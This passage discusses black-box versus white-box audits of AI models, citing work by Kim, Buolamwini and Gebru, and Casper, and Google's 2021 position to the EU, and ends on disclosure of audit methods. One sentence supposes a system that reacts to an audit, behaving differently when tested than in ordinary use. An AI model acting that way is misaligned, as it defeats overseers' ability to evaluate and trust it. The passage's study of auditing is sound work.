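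In practice, an outside auditor often can only query the model. Kim and colleagues describe access to a model's internals as often infeasible, and their method doesn't need it. Buolamwini and Gebru also exposed large errors in commercial services using queries alone. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, and they acknowledge that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires more. They worry that regulators will come to accept black-box audits as the standard. Google, for example, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

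The two positions fit different systems. When a company sells repayment forecasts from a fixed model, a black-box audit can find and reduce large errors with modest resources. Deeper access is much easier to justify for a system that might react to the audit, because more queries of the same kind won't show how it behaves in ordinary use. White-box methods can't settle how it behaves either, because tools for interpreting a model's internal values are still imperfect. Casper and colleagues therefore ask auditors to disclose their access and methods along with their results. For a multiaccuracy certificate, that would include the test class, the tolerance, the source of the labelled cases and whether the provider had seen them.
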